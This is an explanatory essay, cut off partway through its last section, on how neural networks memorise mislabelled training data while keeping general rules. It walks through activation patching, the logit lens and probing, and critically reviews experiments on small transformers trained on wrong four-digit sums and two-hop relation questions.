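# How neural networks memorise training data and still keep general rules, and what activation patching shows about it

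## Memorisation, generalisation and how activation patching tests for them

A neural network learns from examples that each pair an input with a label, which is the answer the network should give. It generalises when it answers correctly on inputs outside its training set. It memorises when it fits particular training examples whose labels do not follow from the general rule. One network can do both. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model that has memorised the false sum "42+58=137" but still completes "87+19=" with 106. The correct answer to the first sum is 100, so the network must somehow depart from the rule there and still follow it for the second.

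Other networks do poorly on new data after training on partly shuffled labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, find that the intermediate layers of such networks retain information from which a simple classifier can still generalise. Accuracy at the output is therefore a poor guide to what a network has learned, and researchers have to look inside it to find out how it holds both rules and exceptions. One of their main tools is activation patching, in which they replace some of the numbers that the network computes on the way to an answer and measure how the answer changes.

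Most of these experiments use deliberately wrong training labels, called noisy labels. If a network answers 100 to 42+58, it may have added the numbers or stored the result, and the answer alone does not show which. If the training label was 137 instead, a network that answers 137 can only have fitted that one example. Researchers can also score the network's answer to a mislabelled input against both the noisy label used in training and the true label, which the network never received.

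How an experimenter corrupts the labels also matters, because a corrupted label can still be wholly or partly correct. If replacement labels are drawn uniformly from ten classes, about one in ten will be correct by chance. A wrong four-digit sum may still share its first digit with the true one. Du and colleagues therefore changed every digit of the sums they corrupted, so that the model could not get any part of the memorised answer by adding correctly.

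### Random labels and the order of learning

According to the overview essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, classical learning theory held that a model flexible enough to memorise arbitrary data should not be expected to generalise, much as a curve that bends to pass through every data point predicts the next point badly.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that successful image classifiers were that flexible. They replaced all the training labels in CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones and trained standard networks without changing any other setting. A network of the Inception type reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test set, which is chance level. The same architecture, trained on the true labels without any of the usual measures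 against overfitting, scored 85.75% on the test set. On ImageNet, a far larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels. The two CIFAR10 results came from the same class of models, so measures of complexity that depend only on what a class can fit cannot explain the difference in test accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues found stronger evidence that memorisation and generalisation can coexist when they varied the share of corrupted labels from none to all. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level, but test error rose steadily with this share, towards the 90% expected from random guessing. At intermediate levels, then, a network can memorise every wrong label and still learn general patterns from the correct ones.

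In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) studied when in training networks memorise and when they learn general patterns. They first trained networks from 100 random starting points for a single pass through the data. On real data, the networks got many examples consistently right or consistently wrong, as expected if some examples fit simple shared patterns and others do not. On pure-noise inputs, the differences between examples were no larger than chance. They then corrupted between 20% and 80% of the training labels and tracked accuracy over time. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, then declined as they fitted the corrupted labels. Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise afterwards.

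That order does not always hold. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found that networks trained on modular arithmetic or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, fitted noisy labels slightly faster than correct ones in the earliest stage of training. Their networks processed the whole training set at every step, and Liu and Lu suggest that a mislabelled example can then influence the weights more than a correctly labelled one. In grokking, generalisation appears only long after the network has fitted its training set.

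Liu and Lu also observed double descent, in which test error rises around the model size that can just fit the training data, then falls as models grow further. Past that size, a larger network fits all the wrong labels and still does at least as well on new inputs as a smaller one.

### The parts of a network

A network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in numbers and computes new ones, its activations, using weights that change during training and stay fixed afterwards. A neuron is one unit within a layer. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment in training, so two checkpoints from the same run usually produce different activations for the same input.

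Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, have some parts of their own. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, fragments of words or single digits) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token position, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the stream as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. Attention heads mainly move information between positions. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, then transform the information at each position separately, and the neurons that later experiments patch sit inside them. Leaving out some details of scaling, the stream $h$ after layer $\ell$ is

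$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

where the last two terms are what that layer's attention heads and MLP have added. Because each component contributes a separate term to a sum, an experimenter can exchange one term and leave the others in that layer alone. A circuit is a subset of the components, together with the connections between them, that carries out a given behaviour.

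### Activation patching step by step

*PatchLens* (2026) gives a small example with two prompts of the same form. The experiment has three runs and a comparison.

1. In the clean run, the network receives "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris". The experimenter saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it receives "The Colosseum is in" and answers "Rome".
3. In the patched run, it receives the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one activation, at a chosen layer and position, with the value saved from the Eiffel Tower run. Everything downstream then recomputes from the altered value.
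4. The experimenter compares the three outputs. If the patched run moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts, and the rest of the network acted on it.

A full study repeats the patched run for many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

To turn the comparison into a number, researchers usually work with logits, the raw scores that a network assigns to each possible answer before converting them into probabilities. Faithfulness places the patched run on a scale between the other two:

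$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupt}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupt}}$$

Suppose the logit for "Paris" is 10 in the clean run, 2 in the corrupted run and 8 in the patched run. Faithfulness is then (8 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.75. A patch that has no effect on the corrupted run scores 0, and one that fully restores the clean logit scores 1. Scores can also fall outside this range, as when a patched logit of 1 gives −0.125. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses the same ratio but cuts it off at 0 and 1. Asiaee also warns against trusting a single average from a limited sample. By the simplest bound in the paper, estimating the mean to within ±0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 740 independent tests.

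The meaning of a value of 0.75 depends on the direction of the patch. The example above used denoising, which puts clean activations into a corrupted run, so 0.75 means that this one activation restored three quarters of the score. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run. In that case, 0.75 means that three quarters of the score remained after the clean activation was replaced, so the activation mattered rather little. Du and colleagues use noising, so a faithfulness near 1 in their results marks a part that the network can do without.

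The "clean" run is the one whose behaviour is being studied, whether or not its label is true. When Du and colleagues study memorisation, the clean prompt is a mislabelled training example, and they track the logit of the wrong answer.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress that denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. If a component C responds only when A and B are both intact, noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising A alone does not restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, denoising either restores the behaviour, but noising A alone does no damage because B is still intact. An experimenter who stopped there would call A unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such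 redundancy in real networks, where some attention heads take over when another head fails. In one study, these heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. If a network stores a memorised label redundantly across many components, noising them one at a time will understate the role of each.

The choice of prompts also limits what patching can find, because a component that behaves identically on both will go undetected. If both prompts are memorised examples, a component that only distinguishes memorised inputs from all others will have much the same activation in each run, so swapping it will have little or no effect. To find such a component, an experimenter has to pair a memorised input with one that the network has not memorised.

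Finally, the choice of score can create or hide an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started, and that accuracy doesn't change until the top answer does. They most trust the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a rival. Du and colleagues' faithfulness score uses the logit of only one answer, which usually works but can also pick up changes that raise many answers' logits at once.

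### Other interventions

Instead of taking the inserted activation from a different input, experimenters can use an edited copy of the network's own activation, with one piece of information removed, or an activation from another checkpoint. In cross-checkpoint patching, the input stays the same, and the experimenter inserts the activation that the network produced for it at an earlier or later point in training. Du and colleagues used this method to see how the same neuron behaves on the same sum before and after memorisation. They had to compare two versions of the network because each version has only one activation for a given input. The method assumes that the later layers use the inserted activation in roughly the same way as they did at the other checkpoint. If training has changed how they use it, a failed patch provides little evidence about where the network stores the memory.

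Ablation is a cruder method, in which the experimenter sets an activation to zero, or to its average over a dataset, and checks which behaviours fail. An activation usually carries several kinds of information at once (that the text is English, that it concerns a landmark, that the landmark is the Colosseum), and ablation disturbs all of them. It is also more likely than patching to push the network into a state it never enters in normal use. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching in most situations for both reasons.

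Patching every component of a large network separately is expensive. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the output. If a patch would change an activation from $z$ to $z'$, the estimated change in the output $y$ is

$$\Delta y \approx (z' - z) \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

This estimate takes two runs and one gradient computation for the whole network, while ordinary patching needs a new run for each component. Edge attribution patching applies the estimate to the connections between components, and Du and colleagues use it to extract circuits. The formula extrapolates linearly from a single point, so it can be wrong where the output doesn't change linearly with the activation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction for these errors. A circuit found this way is best treated as a set of candidates to test with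 ordinary patching.

### Information that is present and information that is used

Some of the evidence on memorisation comes from methods that read activations without changing them. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a layer's activations to test whether it can predict something from them, such as the true label of a mislabelled input. Latent generalisation is a probe's accuracy on true labels, as opposed to the network's own accuracy. The logit lens involves no fitting and applies the network's final output step to an intermediate layer's activations, which shows the answer the network would give at that layer.

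Both methods show that information is present, but not that the network uses it, so Barez and colleagues do not count a probe as mechanistic evidence unless an intervention backs it up. A probe can even compute part of the answer itself. Du and colleagues note that a linear probe on four-digit addition could simply learn which first digit of the sum goes with each pair of leading digits. It would be right about half the time, because it would lack only the carry from the lower digits. A 50% score from such a probe would therefore not be evidence that the network had computed the sum. The logit lens avoids this problem because it has no parameters of its own to train, but it detects only information already in the form that the output layer reads, so a low score does not prove that the information is missing.

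Unlike these methods, patching tests whether the network uses the information. If removing or exchanging that information changes the answer, the network was using it, at least on the inputs tested.

### Four accounts of coexistence

The experiments bear on four accounts of what happens inside a network that has memorised wrong labels.

According to the overwriting account, a network loses the general rule because fitting the wrong labels reorganises its layers. The most obvious evidence for this account is the decline in held-out accuracy that Arpit and colleagues measured.

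On the switching account, the network has two separate mechanisms. It applies the rule to most inputs, and on a memorised input it bypasses the rule and retrieves the stored label.

On the override account, the network computes the rule's answer on every input, and later layers replace that answer when the input is a memorised one. Du and colleagues call this "selective outputting". (When they write in their abstract that memorisation does not override reasoning, they are rejecting what is here the overwriting account.)

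According to the reuse account, the network builds its memorised wrong answers from the intermediate results of the general rule. This is compatible with override, since later layers could use those same results to replace the rule's answer.

| Account | Reading hidden layers on a memorised input | Removing the rule's intermediate results |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | No trace of the true answer, on this input or on new ones | Nothing left to remove |
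| Switching | No trace of the true answer, though the rule works on new inputs | Memorised answer survives |
| Override | True answer appears, then gives way in later layers | Memorised answer may survive |
| Reuse | Intermediate results of the rule appear | Memorised answer suffers |

Accuracy on new inputs is not enough to tell the four accounts apart. High accuracy is evidence against overwriting but fits the other three. Low accuracy could mean that the rule was overwritten, or that an override for the memorised inputs also affects new ones. Liu and Lu describe networks roughly like the second case, in which the rule is intact inside the network but fitting noisy labels suppresses it at the output. Different accounts may also hold for different networks. Du and colleagues corrupted at most 10% of their labels, while Liu and Lu corrupted up to 80%, and a network that can work around a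 few exceptions may be unable to do so when most labels are exceptions.

Override and reuse are also hard to test because both are claims about how early and late parts of the network act together. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one component at a time generally cannot test such claims. Suppose component A feeds component B. If the experimenter patches A, B recomputes from the new input. If the experimenter patches B, A keeps its original value. No run combines a changed A with a B held at a different value from the one it would recompute, so the experiment misses any interaction that appears only in that combination. For example, a neuron that adds 0.5 to the logit of a wrong label while the early layers are intact might add more, or nothing, once they change. Patching both components addresses this problem.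 When Kadu and colleagues did so for two connected groups of attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. They regard that result as exploratory, and the circuit they tested identifies names in a sentence, a task that does not involve memorised labels.

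## Restoring earlier activations in a network trained on wrong sums

Cross-checkpoint patching needs a network that answered an input correctly at one point in training and later gave a memorised wrong answer. Du and colleagues obtained one by training a small transformer on four-digit addition with one sum in twenty wrong. By the end of training, it reproduced the wrong sums and still added new numbers correctly. They then inserted activations from an early checkpoint into the final network, which greatly weakened its memorised answers but barely changed its answers to new sums.

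The final network had probably kept the rule all along, but the patch is not the best evidence for this, because the inserted activations come from a network that could already add.

### The addition task

Each training example is a string such as "1234+4321=5555". Both numbers lie between 1000 and 4999, so the answer always has four digits. The training set contained 40,000 of the 16 million possible sums, or 0.25%. Du and colleagues set aside another 10,000 for validation, and a network that does well on those can hardly be recalling them from training.

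In the main experiment, 2,000 of the training sums (5%) had random numbers in place of their correct answers, each differing from the true sum in every digit. The network has four layers, with four attention heads in each and a residual stream of 256 numbers per position. That makes about three million weights if the layers have the usual proportions. The network started from random weights and trained only on these strings, so it could not have learned arithmetic elsewhere. It trained for 12,000 steps of 2,048 examples each, or about 600 passes through the data.

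Du and colleagues track accuracy on four sets:

| Set | Inputs | Answer that counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Train-Clean | Correctly labelled training sums | True sum |
| Mem-Noisy | Mislabelled training sums | Wrong sum used as the label |
| Mem-Corrected | The same mislabelled sums | True sum, absent from training |
| Validation | New sums | True sum |

Mem-Noisy and Mem-Corrected contain the same inputs with different expected answers, so no answer can match both. For 3012+2473, the expected answer is 7143 in Mem-Noisy and 5485, the true sum, in Mem-Corrected.

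The analysis covers only the first digit of the answer. The network generates its answer one digit at a time, and each digit depends on those before it, so the first largely determines whether the network gives the true sum or the memorised one. Du and colleagues take their measurements at the equals sign, where the network predicts this first digit.

### True sums first, wrong sums later

Early in training, the network gave the true answers to the mislabelled sums, although it had been trained only on wrong answers to them. Its accuracy on Mem-Corrected reached about 100% by step 4,000. This accuracy started to fall, and accuracy on Mem-Noisy started to rise, only after step 5,000, when the network had been through the data about 250 times. At the end of training, it was nearly perfect on Train-Clean, Mem-Noisy and Validation.

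The paper is inconsistent on two details. In the patching experiment, Du and colleagues use a checkpoint from step 1,000 and also report its accuracy on Mem-Corrected as about 100%. Both figures can be right if accuracy had already reached that level by step 1,000 and stayed there. Either way, the checkpoint dates from well before memorisation began. But a reader who assumes the network learned to add only at step 4,000 would wrongly conclude that the patch came from a network that couldn't yet add. The paper also swaps the two answers to 3012+2473 in one sentence, giving the true sum as 7143 instead of 5485.

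Du and colleagues do not claim that networks always learn in this order, and Liu and Lu found the opposite order in the earliest stage of training. The version of the network from the early period is still useful, because it gives the true answer to every input that the final version gets wrong.

Much larger models also learn to solve training problems before they memorise them. In *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two pretrained language models, Llama3 8B and Gemma2 9B, on mathematics problems with worked solutions. These solutions were correct, so memorisation here instead means reproducing their steps. In one problem, a girl sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. A model may first reach the correct total, 72, with wording that differs from the training solution, then copy that solution exactly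 after more passes through the training data.

Kang and colleagues detect copying with perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the training solution. They treat a problem as memorised once its perplexity falls below a threshold $p$. Pre-memorisation accuracy after $m$ passes through the data is then

$$\min\left\{\max_{m' \le m}\left(\text{Acc}_{m'} \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{Perp}_{m'} > p]\right),\ \text{Acc}_m\right\}$$

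It is the best accuracy the model has reached on a problem while still answering in its own way, capped at its current accuracy.

Averaged over the training set, this number closely tracked accuracy on test problems. Kang and colleagues varied the learning rate, the number of passes and the amount of data, and the fit ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect) was between 0.88 and 0.97 for the four pairings of model and dataset. Ordinary training accuracy predicted test accuracy poorly, since models that all came close to 100% on the training set differed widely on the test. The fit is slightly overstated because the researchers chose $p$ for each pairing by trying a range of values. But they kept $p$ fixed across training runs, so it can't explain the differences between runs.

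In another test, models had to begin an answer with a stock phrase such as "We know that", which the training solution did not contain. A model generally still reached the right answer on problems it had solved in its own way before copying the training solution, but its accuracy fell sharply on problems with low pre-memorisation accuracy.

Du and colleagues see the same link between training and test accuracy. Before their network begins to memorise, its accuracy on the mislabelled sums closely matches its accuracy on new ones. Both studies suggest that a network's early answers to training examples are a good measure of how well it has learned the rule. The models of Kang and colleagues had no labels that contradicted the rule, so their study does not show what happens to the rule when a network has to fit such labels.

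### The true digit inside the final network

The final network answers a mislabelled sum with the wrong digit almost every time. To see what it computes before its final answer, Du and colleagues applied the logit lens after each of its four layers, numbered 0 to 3. After layer 2, the lens gave the true first digit for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. After layer 3, it gave the true digit for about 0% and the memorised digit for about 100%.

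The 10% is close to what chance would produce. A sum in this task can begin with any of eight digits, from 2 to 9. If the lens gives the wrong digit half the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other seven, it will give the memorised digit in about 7% of cases. So there is hardly any sign of the memorised answer before the last layer, at least in a form the output layer can decode.

The 50% is harder to interpret, because a network that added only the two leading digits and ignored the carry would also score about that. Unlike a probe, the logit lens cannot have done this addition itself, but layer 2 may have done no more than this. Du and colleagues refer both to intermediate results related to the true answer and to the correct addition, and the measurement better supports the first, weaker description.

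Finding even a partial sum is evidence against a simple version of the switching account, but it doesn't rule out a late switch. A network that starts every sum the same way and branches only in its last layer would produce the same readings, and it would be hard to say whether such a network switches or overrides.

Another test required no access to the activations. Du and colleagues gave the final network mislabelled sums with the true first digit already filled in, as in "3012+2473=5". The network wrote the remaining digits of the true sum almost perfectly, although it had never seen them follow those two numbers in training. It can therefore still apply the rule to numbers whose sum it has memorised wrongly. However, the added digit changes the input. The memorised answer starts with 7, so a 5 in its place may be enough to stop the network from recalling that answer. The test therefore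 does not show that the network was computing the true sum when it answered 7.

### Patching one neuron

Du and colleagues then looked for the memorised answers in individual MLP neurons, because earlier work had found that language models use such neurons for arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) patched neurons one at a time in four pretrained models. In the middle and late layers of Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the model's arithmetic. Many of them responded to a simple numerical pattern. For example, one neuron activates when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226−68, it raises the logit of 158 along with those of its neighbours. Other neurons respond to other patterns that fit 158, and their small contributions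 together make it the top answer. An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the most important neurons to patterns of this kind. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of neurons a "bag of heuristics".

If a network adds in this way, it doesn't need a separate store for exceptions, because training can create an exception by changing how a few existing neurons respond to one pair of numbers. Du and colleagues looked for such changes by comparing each neuron's activation on the same sum at step 1,000 and at the end of training. For each neuron in turn, they replaced the final activation with the early one and measured how much support the memorised digit lost.

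The main example is 3536+4028. The true sum is 7564, and the training label was 6108. In the early network, the neuron with the most influence on this memorised answer is strongly active for results between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The true sum falls in the upper range, and the neuron's activation on this example is 2.07. In the final network, the neuron still responds to the same broad ranges, but its activation on this example has dropped to 0.18. Presumably the neuron makes 7 more likely as the first digit here, so reducing its activation helps the network produce the memorised 6.

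Du and colleagues call this an outlier heuristic, meaning that the neuron keeps its general pattern but departs from it at isolated points. They mapped the pattern with 200,000 random sums from outside the training set. The map has smooth regions with clear boundaries in the early network and is noisier in the final one. Memorisation must therefore have changed the neuron's response to some new sums as well, though evidently not by enough to make the answers wrong.

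An example like this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a search through all the neurons for the one that matters most to a given answer is likely to find one whose activation changed a great deal, however the network stores its exceptions. Du and colleagues show four more examples that look the same. Measuring how much of the network's memory takes this form would require patching more than one neuron at a time.

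### Patching whole layers

In the larger experiment, Du and colleagues replaced all of a layer's MLP activations at once with those the early network had computed for the same sum. They did this for both mislabelled sums and new sums.

Its score differs slightly from ordinary faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{all MLPs}}}{\ell_{\text{final}} - \ell_{\text{all MLPs}}}$$

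Here $\ell$ is the average logit of the answer under study, which is the memorised digit for mislabelled sums and the true digit for new ones. $\ell_{\text{final}}$ comes from the unpatched final network. For $\ell_{\text{all MLPs}}$, the experimenter replaces the activations of every MLP with those from another sum but does not patch the attention heads. A score of 0 means that patching one layer lowered the average logit as much as patching all the MLPs.

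Restoring early activations sharply reduced the score for memorised answers but only slightly affected the score for new sums, where accuracy returned to 100%. That gain must have been small, since the final network was already nearly perfect on new sums, but it suggests that the memorised exceptions had been causing occasional errors on them.

To measure how much each layer matters, Du and colleagues ran a control in which they patched in activations that the final network had computed for another, randomly chosen sum. In the lower layers, these unrelated activations only mildly damaged either kind of answer, so an answer surviving a patch there is little evidence that the patched activations carry what the network needs. The unrelated activations did more damage in the upper layers, so if activations from earlier in training leave the answers to new sums almost unharmed there, they must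 carry something close to what the final network needs.

A separate experiment indicates where the network does its adding. For pairs of new sums, Du and colleagues replaced the output of one component at the equals sign with its output for the other sum. The scores below are ordinary faithfulness, so a low number marks a component that the network needs:

| Layer | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
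| 0 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

Patches at other positions had almost no effect. Attention in layer 0 seems to collect the digits at the equals sign, and the MLPs, especially the last one, seem to turn them into an answer. The last MLP therefore does much of the computation for sums the network has never seen, as well as storing its exceptions.

### Why the patch cannot show that the rule survived

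The final network could have lost the ability to add while its output layer still read the last MLP as it did at step 1,000. In that case, inserting the MLP's early activations would still produce correct answers, because the early network had already done the adding. The outcome would look much the same as the one Du and colleagues report.

Patching activations from one model into another can give the second model an ability it lacks. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), the language model Llama-7B had to track which object was in which box. It was right 66% of the time, while two versions trained further on arithmetic reached 82%. When the researchers inserted the output of one group of attention heads from the better models into Llama-7B, its accuracy rose to their level on the same inputs. Llama-7B could evidently use the better activations but did not produce them by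 itself.

The depth of a patch matters too, since an activation taken from a later layer may already contain most of the answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, exchanged internal states between checkpoints of language models judging whether a person or an AI had written a text. From the middle layers on, exchanging the states at positions after the text carried a changed judgement from one checkpoint to the other, but exchanging those of the text itself did not. By that depth, the patch transfers something closer to the judgement itself than to the information used to make it. Du and colleagues found their main effect in the upper layers, at the position where the network produces its answer.

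On mislabelled sums, a drop in the score shows that the network predicts the 6 in 6108 less strongly, but not that it now predicts the 7 in 7564 instead.

The patch is better evidence about the memorised answers. They weaken when activations from step 1,000 replace the later ones in the upper MLPs, so they depend on something in those MLPs that was absent at step 1,000. The early network had not yet memorised these answers, so the inserted activations could not make up for the loss.

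Even here, one alternative explanation remains. Exchanging activations between checkpoints can disrupt a network whatever they contain, and an answer that rests on small deviations in many neurons may be easier to disrupt than a general rule. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) includes a control for this problem in a small test on 15 pairs of arithmetic problems. The experimenters swapped states between two checkpoints of a model, once from a problem with the opposite carry and once from the same problem, and subtracted the second effect from the first:

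$$\Delta_{\text{carry}} = m(h_{\text{opposite carry}}) - m(h_{\text{same input}})$$

Here $m$ measures how far the model favours the answer that goes with the opposite carry, and $h$ is the inserted state. The second term measures the disruption caused by crossing checkpoints alone. The addition experiment has no such baseline to subtract, because the same-input swap is itself the treatment. The good scores on new sums partly make up for this, since they show that the final network can use early activations in general. A closer equivalent to the baseline would be a patch from another late checkpoint that had already memorised the same wrong sums. If the network still gave the memorised answers after that patch, disruption could not explain why it loses them when the activations come from step 1,000.

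The layer-wise patch also does not isolate the effect of outlier heuristics. It reverses every change that 11,000 steps of training made to a layer's MLP activations on a given sum, including any broad shift across all the neurons. Du and colleagues describe outlier heuristics as driving memorisation, but the experiment shows only that the MLP changes as a whole matter. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against concluding that patched components are *the* mechanism because patching them changes behaviour, when other routes might have the same effect. A more specific test would restore only the neurons that depart from their own general pattern on a given sum, and compare the result with restoring an equal number of other neurons.

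It also remains open whether the upper layers could produce the wrong answers without changes further down. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) uses a comparison between related models that would suit this question. Let $m(U, L)$ be the support for the memorised digit when the lower layers come from checkpoint $U$ and the upper layers from checkpoint $L$. The comparison is

$$D = [m(\text{final},\text{final}) - m(\text{final},\text{early})] - [m(\text{early},\text{final}) - m(\text{early},\text{early})]$$

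Each bracket measures what the final upper layers add. If they add as much to the early lower layers as to the final ones, $D$ is near zero and the exceptions depend on the upper layers alone. A large positive $D$ would mean that memorisation also changed what the lower layers pass to the upper ones. Du and colleagues patched one layer at a time in the final network, so they did not test some of these combinations.

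The better evidence that the rule survived comes from the final network without any inserted activations. It answers new sums almost perfectly, which is hard to explain if the rule was overwritten. It also completes the true sum for mislabelled inputs once it has the right first digit, so the rule still covers the numbers with memorised exceptions. The logit lens shows at least part of the true answer inside the network while it is producing the wrong one. Du and colleagues found that the circuits for memorised and new answers overlap, which also suggests that the rule survived.

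### Few wrong labels and a small network

These findings apply to networks trained on a small share of wrong sums. Du and colleagues also trained on 2% and 10% wrong sums and got similar results, but they expect generalisation to collapse eventually as the share rises.

Du and colleagues chose the smallest of their networks that could both memorise and generalise well. Width seems to matter more than depth for memorising. A network with eight layers but only 128 numbers per position could not fit all the wrong sums, while the four-layer network with 256 could. A network with little spare capacity may be more likely to store the wrong sums in neurons it already uses for addition.

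They also trained a much larger architecture, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with about half a billion weights, from scratch on the same task with 5% wrong sums. The logit lens again showed the true digit in earlier layers and the memorised one in later layers. This extends the finding about the order of computation to a larger network, but it does not test whether outlier heuristics produce the wrong answers there.

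## Removing an intermediate step in a network trained on wrong answers

Testing the reuse account means removing an intermediate result of the rule and checking whether the network gets worse at producing the memorised answers. This is hard with addition, where several digits and carries contribute to the sum at once. Du and colleagues also trained a network on questions with one clear intermediate step, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer by reasoning, the network has to work out that Adam's mentor is Drew, who is called the bridge entity, and then recall that Drew has a crush on Helen.

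If the training label for this question is wrong, the network could link the question's wording directly to the wrong name without using Drew. Yet when Du and colleagues erased the bridge entity from the network's activations, this also weakened the memorised wrong answers, though less than it weakened correct answers to new questions. This favours the view that the network reuses the intermediate step for memorised answers over the view that it switches to a separate route. The evidence is limited because the controls removed less from the activations than the erasure did.

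### The two-hop task

The questions come from an artificial social network with three groups of 20 people. Twenty relations, such as "mentor of", link the first group to the second and the second to the third. The totals in the paper imply that everyone in the first two groups has one link for each relation, which makes 800 facts. Each fact appears in the training data in five wordings. Chaining two links gives 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 questions, 6,400 for training and 1,600 for validation. To answer a validation question, the network has to combine two facts it has seen only separately or in other questions.

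In the main experiment, 5% of the training questions (320) had a randomly chosen name in place of the correct answer. The network had eight layers, each as wide as those in the addition network. Du and colleagues needed the extra depth because a four-layer version reached only 68% accuracy on validation questions when 10% of the labels were wrong. Like the addition network, this one at first tended to give the true answers to mislabelled questions and only later the memorised ones, although its accuracy on the true answers never reached 100%.

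By the end of training, the network gave the memorised name almost every time. A linear probe on layer 5 could still recover the true answer for over 30% of the mislabelled questions, against 5% by chance. Du and colleagues fitted the probe on four fifths of these questions and tested it on the remaining 64, which gives a standard error of about 6 percentage points, far too small to explain the gap.

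Some of the 30% may come from the probe rather than the network, however. Du and colleagues point out that none of the test questions occurred in the probe's training data, but many questions share the same bridge entity and second relation, which together determine the true answer. With 256 training questions spread over 400 such pairs, nearly half of the test questions would have a pair that the probe had already seen. A probe that could read the bridge entity and the relation might therefore have learned some of the answers itself. Even then, the network must have found the bridge entity on questions where it went on to give a memorised answer, which is evidence that it doesn't skip the rule entirely.

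The order of the layers is also similar to that in the addition task. On new questions, the probe's accuracy starts to rise at layer 2, while the memorised names become readable only from layer 4.

### Overlapping circuits

Du and colleagues used edge attribution patching to extract a generalisation circuit, which produces correct answers to new questions, and a memorisation circuit, which produces memorised answers. They did this at four levels of faithfulness, from 90% to 99%. On both tasks the two circuits overlapped heavily, and the generalisation circuit was often a subset of the memorisation circuit. They conclude that memorisation builds on the mechanism for generalisation.

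Any two circuits in one small network will overlap to some extent, though. Both of these have to read a question of the same form and produce a name at the same position. Even without such shared tasks, if the memorisation circuit contained 60% of all connections, about 60% of a randomly chosen circuit would lie inside it. Du and colleagues give no such baseline. It matters most for addition, where the memorisation circuit has so many connections that it would contain much of almost any smaller circuit. A more demanding comparison would use a third behaviour of the same network, such as completing single facts. If the circuit for that behaviour overlapped with the memorisation circuit just as much, the overlap would be weak evidence about reasoning in particular.

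Patching would also miss any component that only marks a question as memorised, because both prompts in each pair were of the same kind, either two mislabelled questions or two new ones.

A shared circuit could also carry different information for each kind of answer. For example, it could compute the bridge entity for one and pass along the question's wording for the other. Du and colleagues therefore tried to remove the bridge entity itself.

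### Erasing the bridge entity

They used iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) developed in *Null It Out* to remove information such as gender from representations of text. Applied to one layer of the two-hop network, it works as follows.

1. The experimenter trains a linear probe to name the bridge entity from the residual stream. The probe has a list of 256 weights for each of the 20 possible people, and each list defines a direction in the space of activations.
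2. The experimenter removes the part of every activation that lies along these directions. What remains is in the probe's null space, where the probe gives every input the same scores.
3. A new probe may still succeed, because several directions can each carry part of the information. The experimenter trains one on the remaining activations, removes its directions as well, and repeats until accuracy falls below 10%. This took no more than three rounds.
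4. The experimenter patches the edited activations back into the network and measures the probability of the answer.

For a single direction $v$ of length 1, the edit to an activation $h$ is

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

The edit had its strongest effect on memorised answers at layer 2.

The edit made the network worse at recalling the wrong answers it had memorised, as the reuse account predicts. If the network retrieved those answers from a separate store, it would not need the bridge entity, and the edit should have left them intact. This conclusion assumes that the edit removed the bridge entity and little else.

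### What else the erasure may have removed

Du and colleagues ran two controls, one removing a random direction and the other removing the average of the bridge-entity vectors. As the paper describes them, each control removed one of the 256 dimensions. The erasure removed up to 20 per round, or up to 60 over three rounds, which is almost a quarter of the space.

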